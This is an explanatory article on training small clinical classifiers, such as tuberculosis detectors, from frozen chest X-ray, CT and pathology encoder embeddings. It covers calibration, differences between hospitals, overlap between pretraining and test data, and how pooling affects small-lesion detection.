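# Training Clinical Classifiers on Frozen Medical-Imaging Embeddings: Few Labels and Performance at New Hospitals

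## What an image embedding is and why hospitals differ

In medical image analysis, an embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network, called the encoder, computes from an image such as a chest X-ray, tissue slide, skin photograph or CT scan. The encoder's developers train it once on a large collection of images, a stage called pretraining. If the collection is large and varied enough for the encoder to serve many later tasks, the encoder is called a foundation model. A hospital that wants to detect a particular disease can keep the encoder frozen, meaning that its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) don't change, and train a small downstream classifier on the embeddings of its own labelled images. Because the classifier is small, tens or hundreds of labelled cases can be enough, whereas training a whole network usually takes many thousands. Whether the classifier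 also works at another hospital is a separate and harder question.

Suppose a hospital has 80 chest X-rays, each labeled tuberculosis (TB) or no TB, and wants a classifier that picks out the patients who should have a sputum test. Eighty is very few for deep learning, but in *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data*, Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues (2022) trained small TB classifiers on 45 X-rays and reported expert-level accuracy on outside patients.

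*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes RAD-DINO, a Microsoft encoder the hospital could use. The encoder turns an X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels, about 268,000 brightness values, into 768 numbers. X-rays with similar content tend to get similar lists of numbers, so a simple rule may be able to separate the TB cases from the rest, even though no single number stands for the size of the heart or a shadow in the upper lung.

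The simplest such rule is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers by its own weight, adds the products together and adds one constant:

score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₇₆₈z₇₆₈

Here the z's are the embedding, and the hospital trains the w's and b. These are 768 weights and one constant, or 769 parameters, compared with about 87 million in RAD-DINO itself. Logistic regression, the usual form of probe, converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 using 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. According to Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO*, pretraining the public version took 882,775 X-rays and 64 graphics processors running for 40 hours. Fitting the probe to 80 embeddings takes seconds on a laptop.

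The hospital could instead fine-tune, which means training some or all of the encoder's weights further on its 80 X-rays. Microsoft advises that good performance typically does not require this. Even the small probe has 769 parameters, almost ten for each label, so many different settings of its weights will fit the 80 cases perfectly, and the training procedure needs some way to choose among them.

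### Three ways to pretrain an encoder

The content of the 768 numbers depends on what the developers trained the encoder to do. One approach, self-supervision, uses images without labels, so any archive of X-rays can serve as training data. RAD-DINO follows a method of this kind called DINOv2, which was first used on ordinary photographs. It trains two copies of the network, a "teacher" and a "student". The student receives small crops of an X-ray, or the X-ray with patches blanked out, and training adjusts its weights until its output matches what the teacher computes from larger views or from the missing patches. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. RadJEPA, a newer image-only encoder, uses a different objective, and *RadJEPA* (2026) reports better results for it than for DINO-style training.

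Another approach matches images to their reports. Radiologists write a few sentences about most X-rays they read, which gives developers ready-made descriptions of the images. Developers train an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that the embedding of an X-ray ends up close to the embedding of its own report and far from those of other patients' reports. This is called contrastive learning, and the best-known model of this kind, CLIP, learned from photographs and captions on the web. *From Adults to Children* (2026) lists BioViL and CheXzero among the chest X-ray versions. The approach is weak on whatever radiologists leave out of their reports. Reports on healthy chests often consist of one stock phrase, so the training pushes quite different healthy chests towards the same embedding. The approach is also weak on rare diseases. Pérez-García and colleagues found that fewer than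 1% of the 227,800 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public American dataset used to train several of these encoders, mentioned tuberculosis.

The same team tested how much detail embeddings keep that reports leave out. On about 60,000 X-rays whose reports noted no findings, a linear classifier identified the patient's sex with 99.6% accuracy from RAD-DINO embeddings, compared with 86.0% and 75.1% from those of two report-trained encoders, BiomedCLIP and BioViL-T. The encoders also differ in image resolution and training data, so the method of pretraining may not explain the whole gap, though the team expected those factors to matter less for sex than for disease. The extra detail may include a faint sign of disease, or it may include a trace of which hospital took the picture, which a classifier can use as a shortcut.

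The oldest approach is to collect images that already carry a diagnosis and train the network to reproduce it. *Foundation Ark* (2023) describes an encoder trained this way on the pooled expert labels of many public datasets. Google's CXR Foundation, the encoder behind the 45-image result, began with a variant called supervised contrastive learning. *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022) describes how this method pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The labels were coarse, normal or abnormal, and software had extracted them from radiology reports with some errors. Training on such labels will mainly teach the encoder to separate normal images from abnormal ones, which helps with TB but does little to distinguish TB from pneumonia.

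Developers increasingly mix these approaches. The current version of CXR Foundation trains on labels and reports together. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of a report-matching encoder on up to 3.5 million X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. They found that adding simple labels for tubes and lines improved the encoder, which surprised them because it already had millions of reports to learn from.

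### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Suppose the hospital has trained its probe and tries it on ten new patients. The five with TB get predicted probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The five without TB get 0.75, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Pairing each TB patient with each patient without TB gives 25 pairs, and the TB patient has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

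AUROC describes only the ranking. To decide who gets a sputum test, the hospital has to pick a threshold and flag everyone at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of TB patients whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of patients without TB whom it correctly leaves alone. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

| Threshold | TB patients flagged | Patients without TB left alone | Sensitivity | Specificity |
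|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.78 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 100% |

The World Health Organization recommends at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a test used to decide who gets laboratory testing for TB. None of these three thresholds meets both minimums.

Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs. Among patients with a prediction of 0.2, for example, about one in five should have TB. Ten patients are too few to check each level of prediction, but the averages can be compared. The mean prediction here is 0.49, which is close to the half of patients who have TB. If every prediction were halved, the ranking would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.84. But the mean prediction would drop to about 0.25 while half the patients still had TB, and the classifier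 would flag nobody at a threshold of 0.50. A classifier can therefore keep the same AUROC at a new hospital and still be useless at the threshold its developers chose.

### Four ways a new site can differ

A site is a hospital, laboratory or scanner that produced a group of images. Sites differ in how they acquire images, which patients they see, how common the disease is among those patients and how they assign labels. Most of the examples below come from commercial TB-detection software, not small classifiers on embeddings, but both kinds of system would encounter these differences because they are differences between sites.

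Image acquisition covers the machine, its settings and the processing of the picture. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) ran CAD4TB, a program that scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, on X-rays of 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho. To reach 90% sensitivity, version 7 of the program needed a threshold of 7 on one X-ray machine, 39 on another, and between 26 and 29 on the other three. The hardware doesn't explain all of that spread, because the 39 is based on only 17 TB cases and the machines imaged different people, with one machine taking all the South African images. Still, a hospital that copied its threshold from a site with a different machine would have no good reason to expect the same sensitivity.

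The patient population matters because X-rays vary among people with the same disease, and also among people without it. In the same study, the program's AUROC was 0.89 in people with no history of TB and 0.76 in people who had had it before, whose old scars can resemble active disease. It was 0.92 in people under 35 and 0.79 in people 60 and over. Advanced HIV changes how TB looks even more, since a weakened immune system may not produce the cavities that make TB easy to see. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) reports that another program, qXR, detected 58 of 116 TB patients at its default threshold at a Maputo clinic for advanced HIV. Of the 143 patients whose X-rays it rated normal, 43 had a TB diagnosis.

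The choice of patients without TB matters as much as the choice of patients with it. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested encoders that compare an X-ray with a written description, without training them further. They scored the same 200 TB images against 800 healthy people and then against 800 people with other illnesses. The AUROC of one encoder, MedSigLIP, was 0.953 against the healthy people and 0.647 against the people with other illnesses. So if the hospital's 80 X-rays come from TB patients and from healthy staff at a routine check-up, its classifier may have learned to recognise illness in general.

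Disease prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, was 49% among the X-rayed patients in Maputo. It was 15% among the 1,890 people, most of them with symptoms, studied in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025), and about 3% among the participants from Lesotho's household survey in the CAD4TB study. Suppose a classifier had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in all three groups. Per thousand patients in Maputo, it would flag 392 with TB and 102 without, so about four in five flagged patients would have TB. In the Lesotho survey, it would flag 24 with TB and 194 without, so only about one in nine would. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect sensitivity, specificity or AUROC, but it does affect calibration, because probabilities learned where half the patients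 are ill are far too high where 3% are.

What counts as TB in a dataset depends on how the cases were labelled. Nzimande and colleagues counted a case only if a sputum culture or a genetic test found the bacterium. In Maputo the reference was the diagnosis in the clinic's records, and laboratory tests had confirmed only 24 of the 116. VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset that Akhtar and colleagues used, takes its labels from the consensus of five radiologists reading the image. These definitions will disagree about some patients, so a classifier trained under one and tested under another will score lower. This affects the 50% sensitivity reported in Maputo, because some of the 58 patients the program missed may not have had TB. Sputum tests also miss many cases in advanced HIV, so there is no reliable way to find out how many of the 58 had the disease.

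External validation means testing a classifier on patients from a site not involved in its development, which exposes it to several of these differences at once. Akhtar and colleagues trained a conventional network, not a probe on a frozen encoder, on 5,280 X-rays from the TB dataset TBX11K. The averaged predictions of five training runs reached an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out images from the same dataset. The same system scored 0.629 on X-rays from Shenzhen in China and 0.629 on X-rays from Montgomery County in the United States. The control patients in those two sets all had normal X-rays, while half of those in TBX11K were ill with something else, so the patient mix should have made the outside tests easier.

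## Choosing an encoder and extracting the embedding

The hospital with 80 labelled X-rays has to choose an encoder before it can train a classifier. The choice affects every later step, because a classifier can't use a detail that the encoder left out of the embedding. The hospital should first check whether the encoder suits the images and the task, and then whether the encoder's pretraining images overlap with the images the hospital will test on. After that, it should consider the encoder's size, cost and licence, whether the developer publishes fixed versions, and whether there is evidence that the embeddings stay stable across sites.

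### Medical and general-purpose encoders

Some encoders learned from medical images and others from ordinary photographs. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, compared five of them on chest X-rays:

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Weights | Embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | about 880,000 chest X-rays | 87 million | 768 |
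| MedSigLIP | medical images with text | 428 million | 1,152 |
| BiomedCLIP | about 15 million images with text from scientific articles | 86 million | 512 |
| DINOv2 (base size) | about 142 million photographs | 87 million | 768 |
| DINOv3 (largest size) | about 1.69 billion photographs | 6.7 billion | 4,096 |

They trained linear probes to detect an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions. The X-rays came from two public American datasets, MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14, and from Emory University's private archive. The mean AUROC was about 0.84 for RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, 0.79 for BiomedCLIP and 0.77 for the two general-purpose encoders. DINOv3 scored lower than RAD-DINO despite having 77 times as many weights.

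For chest X-rays, pretraining the encoder on chest X-rays helps. The cleanest comparison is between RAD-DINO and DINOv2, which share an architecture, embedding length and training method but learned from different images. On the Emory X-rays, which RAD-DINO had not seen in pretraining, RAD-DINO scored 0.826 for an enlarged heart and 0.806 for lung lesions, while DINOv2 scored 0.755 and 0.720.

In pathology the size of the advantage depends on the task. *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models* (2024) compared tissue encoders with one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the ImageNet encoder trailed by more on predicting biomarkers, such as a tumour's mutations, than on detecting cancer. A larger tissue encoder isn't always better. In *Semi-supervised learning for automated perineural invasion detection*, which concerns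 tumours growing along nerves, UNI reached an F1 score of 0.826 and Virchow-2, about twice its size, reached 0.740. (F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flagged cases that are correct.) The test set had only 45 slides, so this result is weak evidence about other tasks.

General-purpose encoders do well in some settings. *Low-resource finetuning of foundation models beats state-of-the-art in histopathology* (2024) found that DINOv2 outperformed two tissue encoders of the time, CTransPath and RetCCL, at detecting a genetic defect in bowel cancer, but only after fine-tuning. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that DINOv3 features work well for CT but less well for more specialised kinds of image, where it recommends light fine-tuning instead of a linear probe.

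The encoder should also suit the task. Ilse and colleagues connected encoders to a program that writes X-ray reports. MedImageInsight, a Microsoft encoder trained on images with text, scored slightly higher than RAD-DINO at naming findings (51.0 against 50.1 out of 100). At spotting misplaced tubes, RAD-DINO scored 30.2 and MedImageInsight 29.8, a difference within the uncertainty. When the team continued RAD-DINO's pretraining on Mayo Clinic X-rays, its tube score rose to 41.3, but its findings score rose only to 51.1. The test X-rays also came from Mayo, so some of the gain may be specific to Mayo's images.

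### Overlap between pretraining and test images

If the encoder was pretrained on the test images, the test no longer measures how well the classifier will do on new patients. The encoder may represent its training images more sharply than new ones. The problem may be worse for an encoder trained on reports, because training pulled the embedding of each test X-ray towards the embedding of a text that names the diagnosis. Splitting the hospital's data by patient doesn't help, because the encoder was trained on the test images before the hospital had it.

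Kidney cancer slides give the clearest sign of inflated scores. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), which introduced UNI, compared it with an older encoder, REMEDIS. On slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour samples from many hospitals, REMEDIS had the higher balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), 97.3% against 94.7%. On slides from outside TCGA, REMEDIS fell to 79.0% and UNI scored 96.3%. UNI's developers call this evidence of data contamination. UNI did well on the outside slides, so they can't have been harder for every encoder, but REMEDIS might also transfer badly for other reasons.

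Exposure doesn't raise every score. CTransPath also learned from TCGA slides, yet UNI's lead over it in the same kidney task was larger on TCGA (5.5 points) than outside it (2.4 points). Results for chest X-rays are also mixed, even for images that the classifiers themselves had trained on. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested classifiers on frozen RAD-DINO embeddings and compared cases whose X-rays were in the classifiers' training data with the rest. On one set of questions, accuracy was 96.4% for the training cases and 93.5% for the rest. On another, balanced accuracy was 61.9% for the training cases and 66.9% for the rest.

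A hospital can often measure the overlap directly. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, compared the image identifiers in RAD-DINO's published training list with those of 29,083 MIMIC-CXR X-rays they planned to use, and found 28,102 of them (96.6%) on the list. Only 228 of the 10,479 patients had no image on the list, too few to test separately, so the team added a control encoder trained on a different dataset, CheXpert. When they combined each encoder's embeddings with the patients' earlier diagnoses, RAD-DINO significantly improved AUROC and the control did not. RAD-DINO may be the better encoder, or it may have benefited from being trained on the same images, and this experiment can't show which.

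Public benchmarks often test an encoder on a dataset that was used to pretrain it. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025) compared CXR Foundation with MedImageInsight, but Google's model card for *CXR Foundation* lists 243,324 MIMIC-CXR images among the encoder's pretraining data. For that encoder, only the NIH-CXR14 results come from a dataset it wasn't pretrained on.

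For tissue slides, removing shared patients is not enough, because the training and test sets can still share hospitals. Each TCGA slide has a code that identifies the hospital, the patient and the slide. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used these codes to audit datasets for models that answer questions about slides. In one dataset, WSI-VQA, the training and test sets shared no patients, but every hospital in the test set also appeared in the training set. The audit covered the data used to train the question-answering stage, not the encoders' pretraining data. Developers often don't publish pretraining data, but the same comparison of codes works when they do.

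The safest test images are private or were collected after pretraining ended. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Prov-GigaPath, a tissue encoder pretrained on data from before March 2023 and tested on 403 bowel cancer patients from after that date. If it is unclear whether test images were in the pretraining data, the review advises reporting that uncertainty instead of assuming contamination. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) describes a program that reads a breast cancer marker from ordinary stained slides. Its encoder had been pretrained on all 490 of the TCGA test slides, so the developers treat the results on Yale slides, which were not in the pretraining data, as their main evidence.

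A benchmark that covers many datasets can be rerun on subsets of them to check whether overlap with the encoders' training data changed the ranking. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* repeated its analysis without the datasets that any encoder was known to have been trained on. It then used only datasets that must be requested from a person, because developers who collect images from the web are unlikely to have those.

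### Cost, licence, version and stability

A frozen encoder only has to process each image once, after which the hospital can reuse the saved result, so even a large encoder may be practical for a few thousand X-rays. Slides require more computation because one slide can contain tens of thousands of pieces. The HER2 reader limits computation by using an encoder with 22 million weights, which outputs 384 numbers, and processing at most 400 pieces per slide. Longer embeddings also make the classifier larger. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained a small network on the 4,096 numbers from the largest DINOv3, and that network had about 2.1 million weights.

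The hospital should read the encoder's licence before it starts labelling, since permission to do research with an encoder may not cover use on patients. Google attaches its own terms of use to CXR Foundation. It offers the encoder through its cloud service and as weights that a hospital can run on its own computers, which matters where patient images may not leave the building.

A probe works only with the exact encoder that produced its training embeddings. RAD-DINO outputs 768 numbers both before and after the Mayo pretraining, but the 41st number need not mean the same thing in both versions. The hospital should therefore record the encoder's name and version (for CXR Foundation, 2.0.0) and keep a copy of the weights and preprocessing code. It should also recompute embeddings that someone else supplied. Bui and colleagues re-extracted the image features in a published dataset and found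 that the 18 columns held 11 disease scores rather than an image embedding. Those 11 columns matched the original perfectly, and the other seven were all zeros because they stood for diseases the network had never learned.

The last comparison is of published results on stability across hospitals, because encoders with similar accuracy can differ widely in stability. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the tissue encoders Phikon-v2 and Virchow had similar balanced accuracy on one TCGA test (0.921 and 0.909), but scored 0.023 and 0.761 on an index of how much embeddings group by tissue rather than by hospital.

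### Preparing the image

An encoder's input images should be prepared the same way as its pretraining images. If the hospital prepares them differently, the encoder will still output 768 numbers, without an error message.

Resolution affects small findings most. The median calcification (a small, dense deposit) in one set of X-rays that Muthyala and colleagues used is 28 pixels wide in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Shrinking the image to RAD-DINO's 518 pixels leaves about 14, and BiomedCLIP's 224 leaves about 6. RAD-DINO would run on a 224-pixel image enlarged to 518, but enlarging it wouldn't restore the lost detail. Google recommends at least 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for CXR Foundation. If the encoder's developers added borders to rectangular X-rays instead of stretching them, the hospital should do the same, because stretching changes the apparent width of the heart.

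Bit depth sets how many brightness levels an image file can hold. X-ray machines often produce 16-bit files, with up to 65,536 levels, while many public datasets contain 8-bit files, with 256. Muthyala and colleagues converted the 16-bit Emory X-rays by choosing a minimum and maximum brightness and spreading the values between them evenly over 256 levels. They avoided histogram equalisation, which redistributes brightness to increase contrast, because earlier work had linked it to shortcuts and worse results at other hospitals. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that scales every image to the range 0 to 1, standardises all datasets with the same constants and uses no dataset-specific contrast adjustment.

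On CT, choosing the brightness range is called windowing. CT values run from about −1,000 for air through 0 for water to 1,000 or more for dense bone. Dividing this range into 256 gray levels puts nearly eight units in each, which blurs small differences between soft tissues. A narrow window keeps those differences but turns the lungs solid black. The right window depends on the disease and on the images used to pretrain the encoder.

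For tissue, magnification is the equivalent of resolution. The HER2 reader cuts slides into squares of 256 pixels at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so each covers 128 micrometres of tissue, and shrinks them to 224 pixels. If a laboratory scans at 0.25 micrometres per pixel and cuts squares of 256 pixels, cells will be twice as large in the encoder's input as they were in training, so the laboratory has to rescale by physical size.

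Most encoders expect three colour channels, so software copies a grey X-ray into all three. Tissue and skin images are already in colour, but their colours vary with the stain, scanner, camera and lighting. Some developers try to make encoders less sensitive to this variation. For example, *SRA* (2024) describes randomly varying the strength of the two standard tissue stains during pretraining. With any encoder, the hospital should first apply the developer's colour scaling, then consider further correction separately.

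### Pooling: from many patches to one embedding

RAD-DINO is a vision transformer. It divides the 518-pixel-wide X-ray into a 37-by-37 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each of the 1,369 patches into a list of 768 numbers called a patch token. It also adds a summary token, a list of the same length that doesn't correspond to any patch. Each layer updates every token using information from the others. The hospital then has to reduce the 1,370 final tokens to one embedding, a step called pooling.

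The most common choice is to keep only the summary token. In encoders trained like RAD-DINO, this token is trained to describe the whole image. MedSigLIP has no summary token, but a final layer combines the patches into one vector that describes the whole image.

Another option is to average all the patch tokens. A finding that fills half the lungs changes hundreds of patches and clearly shifts the average. A nodule that changes one patch affects only 1/1,369 of the average, so it can be lost among ordinary differences between healthy chests. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) notes that the developers of Virchow recommend joining the summary token and the patch average.

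If someone has marked the suspicious region, the hospital can average the embeddings of only the patches that touch it. If a nodule spans four patches, each gets a quarter of the weight in the average. This is called region-restricted or patch-local pooling.

The hospital can save storage by deciding early which tokens to keep. At two bytes per number, the summary token of one X-ray takes about 1.5 kilobytes, while all 1,370 tokens take about 2.1 megabytes. For 10,000 X-rays, that is about 15 megabytes for the summary tokens alone or 21 gigabytes for all the tokens. But keeping the patch tokens lets the hospital try other kinds of pooling without running the encoder again.

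### Attention-based pooling for tissue slides

A tissue slide is too large for an encoder to process at once. Software cuts it into patches, usually called tiles, and the encoder computes one embedding for each. A label such as "HER2 positive" applies to the whole slide, and nobody has marked which tiles show it. Training on groups of items with one label per group is called multiple-instance learning. The simplest approach averages the tile embeddings, but a small tumour barely changes the average when thousands of other tiles are healthy.

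Attention-based multiple-instance learning replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights from the slide labels. With tile embeddings h₁ to hₙ, it gives tile k a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums:

sₖ = w · tanh(V hₖ)

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

slide embedding = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Training adjusts the matrix V and the vector w together with the classifier. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

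Suppose a slide has three tiles, and each tile's embedding has two numbers, the first higher in healthy tissue and the second higher in tumour. Suppose also that V leaves the embeddings unchanged and that training has produced w = (−1, 2).

| Tile | Embedding | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (1.0, 0.0) | −0.76 | 0.06 |
| Mostly healthy | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| Tumour | (0.0, 2.0) | 1.93 | 0.85 |

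The score of the second tile, for instance, is −1 × tanh(0.8) + 2 × tanh(0.2) = −0.66 + 0.39 = −0.27. The weighted sum gives a slide embedding of (0.13, 1.72), close to the tumour tile. A plain average would give (0.60, 0.73), in which the tumour is much less obvious, and with a thousand healthy tiles the tumour would have almost no effect on the average.

Attention pooling has more weights to train than plain averaging. With 384-number embeddings and a V that maps them to 128 numbers, V alone has 49,152 weights, while a linear probe on the plain average has 385. With few labelled slides, the attention weights may favour tiles that separate the training cases only by chance. Other ways of combining tiles train fewer weights. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Histological Grading in Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2025) tried attention and also sorted tiles into clusters, describing each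 slide by the share of its tiles in each cluster. This gives a logistic regression only a short list of numbers to work with. A third method matched tiles against written descriptions with no training, and its AUROC was only 0.63 with one encoder and 0.60 with another. Some newer encoders, such as TITAN, take in large regions of a slide and output one embedding for the whole slide, so the pooling is already built in.

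### Combining the slices of a CT scan

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, often several hundred. An encoder built for flat images processes one slice at a time, sometimes with the slices above and below in the other two colour channels. The hospital then pools over slices as it would over tiles. Averaging works for a disease that affects most of the lung. But a 6-millimetre nodule appears in about six of 300 slices at 1-millimetre spacing, so those slices make up only 2% of the average, and the nodule's signal has already been pooled with the rest of each slice. Taking the highest value of each number in the embedding across slices keeps a strong signal from a single slice, but also keeps any artefact that produces a high value. Attention pooling works as it does for tiles.

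None of these methods uses the order of the slices, so they can't tell a nodule that runs through six neighbouring slices from six unrelated spots. Three-dimensional encoders avoid this by processing blocks of the scan, which takes more computing. With either kind of encoder, scans with different slice spacings need resampling to a common spacing first. Otherwise, a hospital with 5-millimetre slices would supply a fifth as many slices as one with 1-millimetre slices, and each would blur together more tissue.

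### The small-lesion study

Muthyala and colleagues also measured how much fine detail is lost in pooling. They used 492,724 frontal X-rays (112,120 from NIH-CXR14, 243,324 from MIMIC-CXR and 137,280 from Emory). They inserted a mark at a random position in half of the images and trained a linear probe on the embeddings to separate marked images from clean ones. The marks included dots, lines and squares a few pixels wide, small blurred squares, a fine net-like texture resembling lung scarring, and a faint haze. They covered between 0.0003% and 0.39% of the image, compared with about 0.01% for a 4-millimetre nodule.

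Probes on the summary token performed close to chance, with a headline AUROC range of 0.500 to 0.524, though the study's full results include higher scores. For the dots, lines and squares, 76 of the 90 results were 0.51 or lower, and the highest was 0.604, for MedSigLIP on 8-pixel squares. The two largest encoders, DINOv3 and MedSigLIP, scored about 0.69 to 0.77 on blurred squares 64 pixels wide, which are among the largest marks. Averaging all the patches did no better on the smallest marks. A frozen ResNet-50, an older kind of network that scans the image with small filters and has no summary token, also scored 0.500 on blurred squares 4 and 8 pixels wide, so the problem isn't limited to transformers. The marks were visible in the images, since a ResNet-50 fine-tuned end to end detected the dots, lines and squares in NIH-CXR14 with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

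Patch-local pooling, which averaged only the patches touching the mark, scored close to 1.0 using the same run of the encoder. Its average gain over the summary token was between 0.41 and 0.49 for the five transformers. The team concludes that the signal remains in the patch tokens and that pooling over the whole image removes it.

These near-perfect scores call for some caution. On 4-pixel blurred squares, the patch-local probes reached at least 0.994 on NIH-CXR14, while a fine-tuned ResNet-50 that received only a window around the right spot reached 0.685. In a control, the team inserted marks at each encoder's input size, so the marks did not shrink. Neither kind of pooling could then detect a 4-pixel mark, and for marks of 16 and 32 pixels the patch-local probes scored 0.692 to 0.994 and the summary token 0.505 to 0.895. It is odd that marks were easier to find after shrinking. One possible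 explanation is that the team averaged a different number of patches in marked and clean images, and the probe used that difference instead of the mark. The main text specifies which patches the team averaged in marked images but not in clean ones. The control still supports the conclusion, but with a smaller effect.

Ordinary disease tests would not have revealed any of this, because adding the marks to test images lowered the average AUROC for enlarged heart, lung fluid and lung lesions by at most 0.0013. A good disease score also doesn't predict sensitivity to small marks. On blurred squares 64 pixels wide, RAD-DINO scored about 0.54 and the general-purpose DINOv2 about 0.61, although RAD-DINO did better on disease.

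### Real lesions and the need for a known region

The team then tested real lesions from ChestX-Det10, a set of 3,543 NIH-CXR14 images in which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They used 347 calcifications, 955 nodules and 160 masses. Probes on the summary token classified whether an image contained each type of lesion, and they did worse on the smaller lesions in 14 of 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type. The largest gap was for RAD-DINO on nodules, with 0.611 for the smaller half and 0.854 for the larger half.

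Next they trained probes to separate the boxes from random regions of the same size in images without that lesion. The table gives the AUROC with the summary token and then with patch-local pooling:

| Encoder | Calcification | Nodule | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.801 → 0.946 | 0.836 → 0.964 | 0.862 → 0.991 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.811 → 0.975 | 0.805 → 0.955 | 0.766 → 0.977 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.690 → 0.900 | 0.688 → 0.899 | 0.746 → 0.959 |
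| DINOv2 | 0.658 → 0.928 | 0.724 → 0.900 | 0.562 → 0.948 |
| DINOv3 | 0.805 → 0.924 | 0.756 → 0.921 | 0.702 → 0.964 |

Patch-local pooling improved every result and mostly removed the disadvantage for smaller lesions. But part of the improvement may come from anatomy, because the paper doesn't mention keeping the random regions inside the lungs. If some fell on a shoulder or the background, a patch-local probe could score well by recognising lung tissue, which the summary token can't do because it is the same for every region. Data overlap is another concern, since RAD-DINO's pretraining included NIH-CXR14. The team reasonably argues that this exposure can't explain the recovery, because RAD-DINO gained the least from patch-local pooling, but exposure may still have helped RAD-DINO's summary token.

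The bigger obstacle is that patch-local pooling uses the radiologists' boxes to choose the patches, and a hospital that wants software to find nodules doesn't have those boxes. Testing every patch instead would produce too many false positives. If a probe wrongly flagged 5% of healthy patches, it would flag about 68 of the 1,369 patches in every healthy X-ray. The team therefore treats its results as an upper limit on what region-based pooling can achieve. A working system would need another way to propose regions, such as a trained detector or the encoder's own attention maps. The method works as it stands for tasks where the region is already known, such as measuring a nodule that a radiologist has marked.

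### CheXFound: learning where to look

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration*, offer a way to use the patch tokens without boxes. They pretrained an encoder called CheXFound on 1,005,733 chest X-rays from 13 public datasets, using the DINOv2 method, and froze it. On top they trained a classifier called GLoRI, which works much like attention-based pooling for slides. It learns a separate list of numbers, called a query, for each disease. For a patch with token u, and with q as the query, the weight is:

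weight = exp(q · Ku / √D) / (sum of the same term over all patches)

Here K is a learned matrix and D is the length of the query. Dividing by √D keeps the exponents from growing too large. The classifier uses these weights to sum the patches (after another learned matrix has transformed them), appends the summary token, and predicts from both. Each disease has its own query, so the weights for a nodule can be concentrated on one spot while those for an enlarged heart cover the middle of the chest. Training needs only the usual labels for whole images.

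The team compared this classifier with a linear probe on CheXFound's summary token:

| Test set | Task | Test images | Linear probe | GLoRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-LT 24 | 40 findings | 51,775 | 0.799 | 0.830 |
| CheXpert | 5 findings | 518 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Shenzhen | tuberculosis | 134 | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| Montgomery | tuberculosis | 28 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| JSRT | lung nodules | 50 | 0.856 | 0.975 |

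The largest gain was on nodules, as expected from the small-lesion study, but the team did not report results by lesion size. The nodule test set has only 50 images, and the 95% intervals for the two scores run from 0.741 to 0.948 and from 0.931 to 1.000, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The 28 Montgomery images are too few to show much of a difference. The team kept the CXR-LT 24 and CheXpert test images and every image from the three smaller datasets out of pretraining, so direct overlap shouldn't explain the results.

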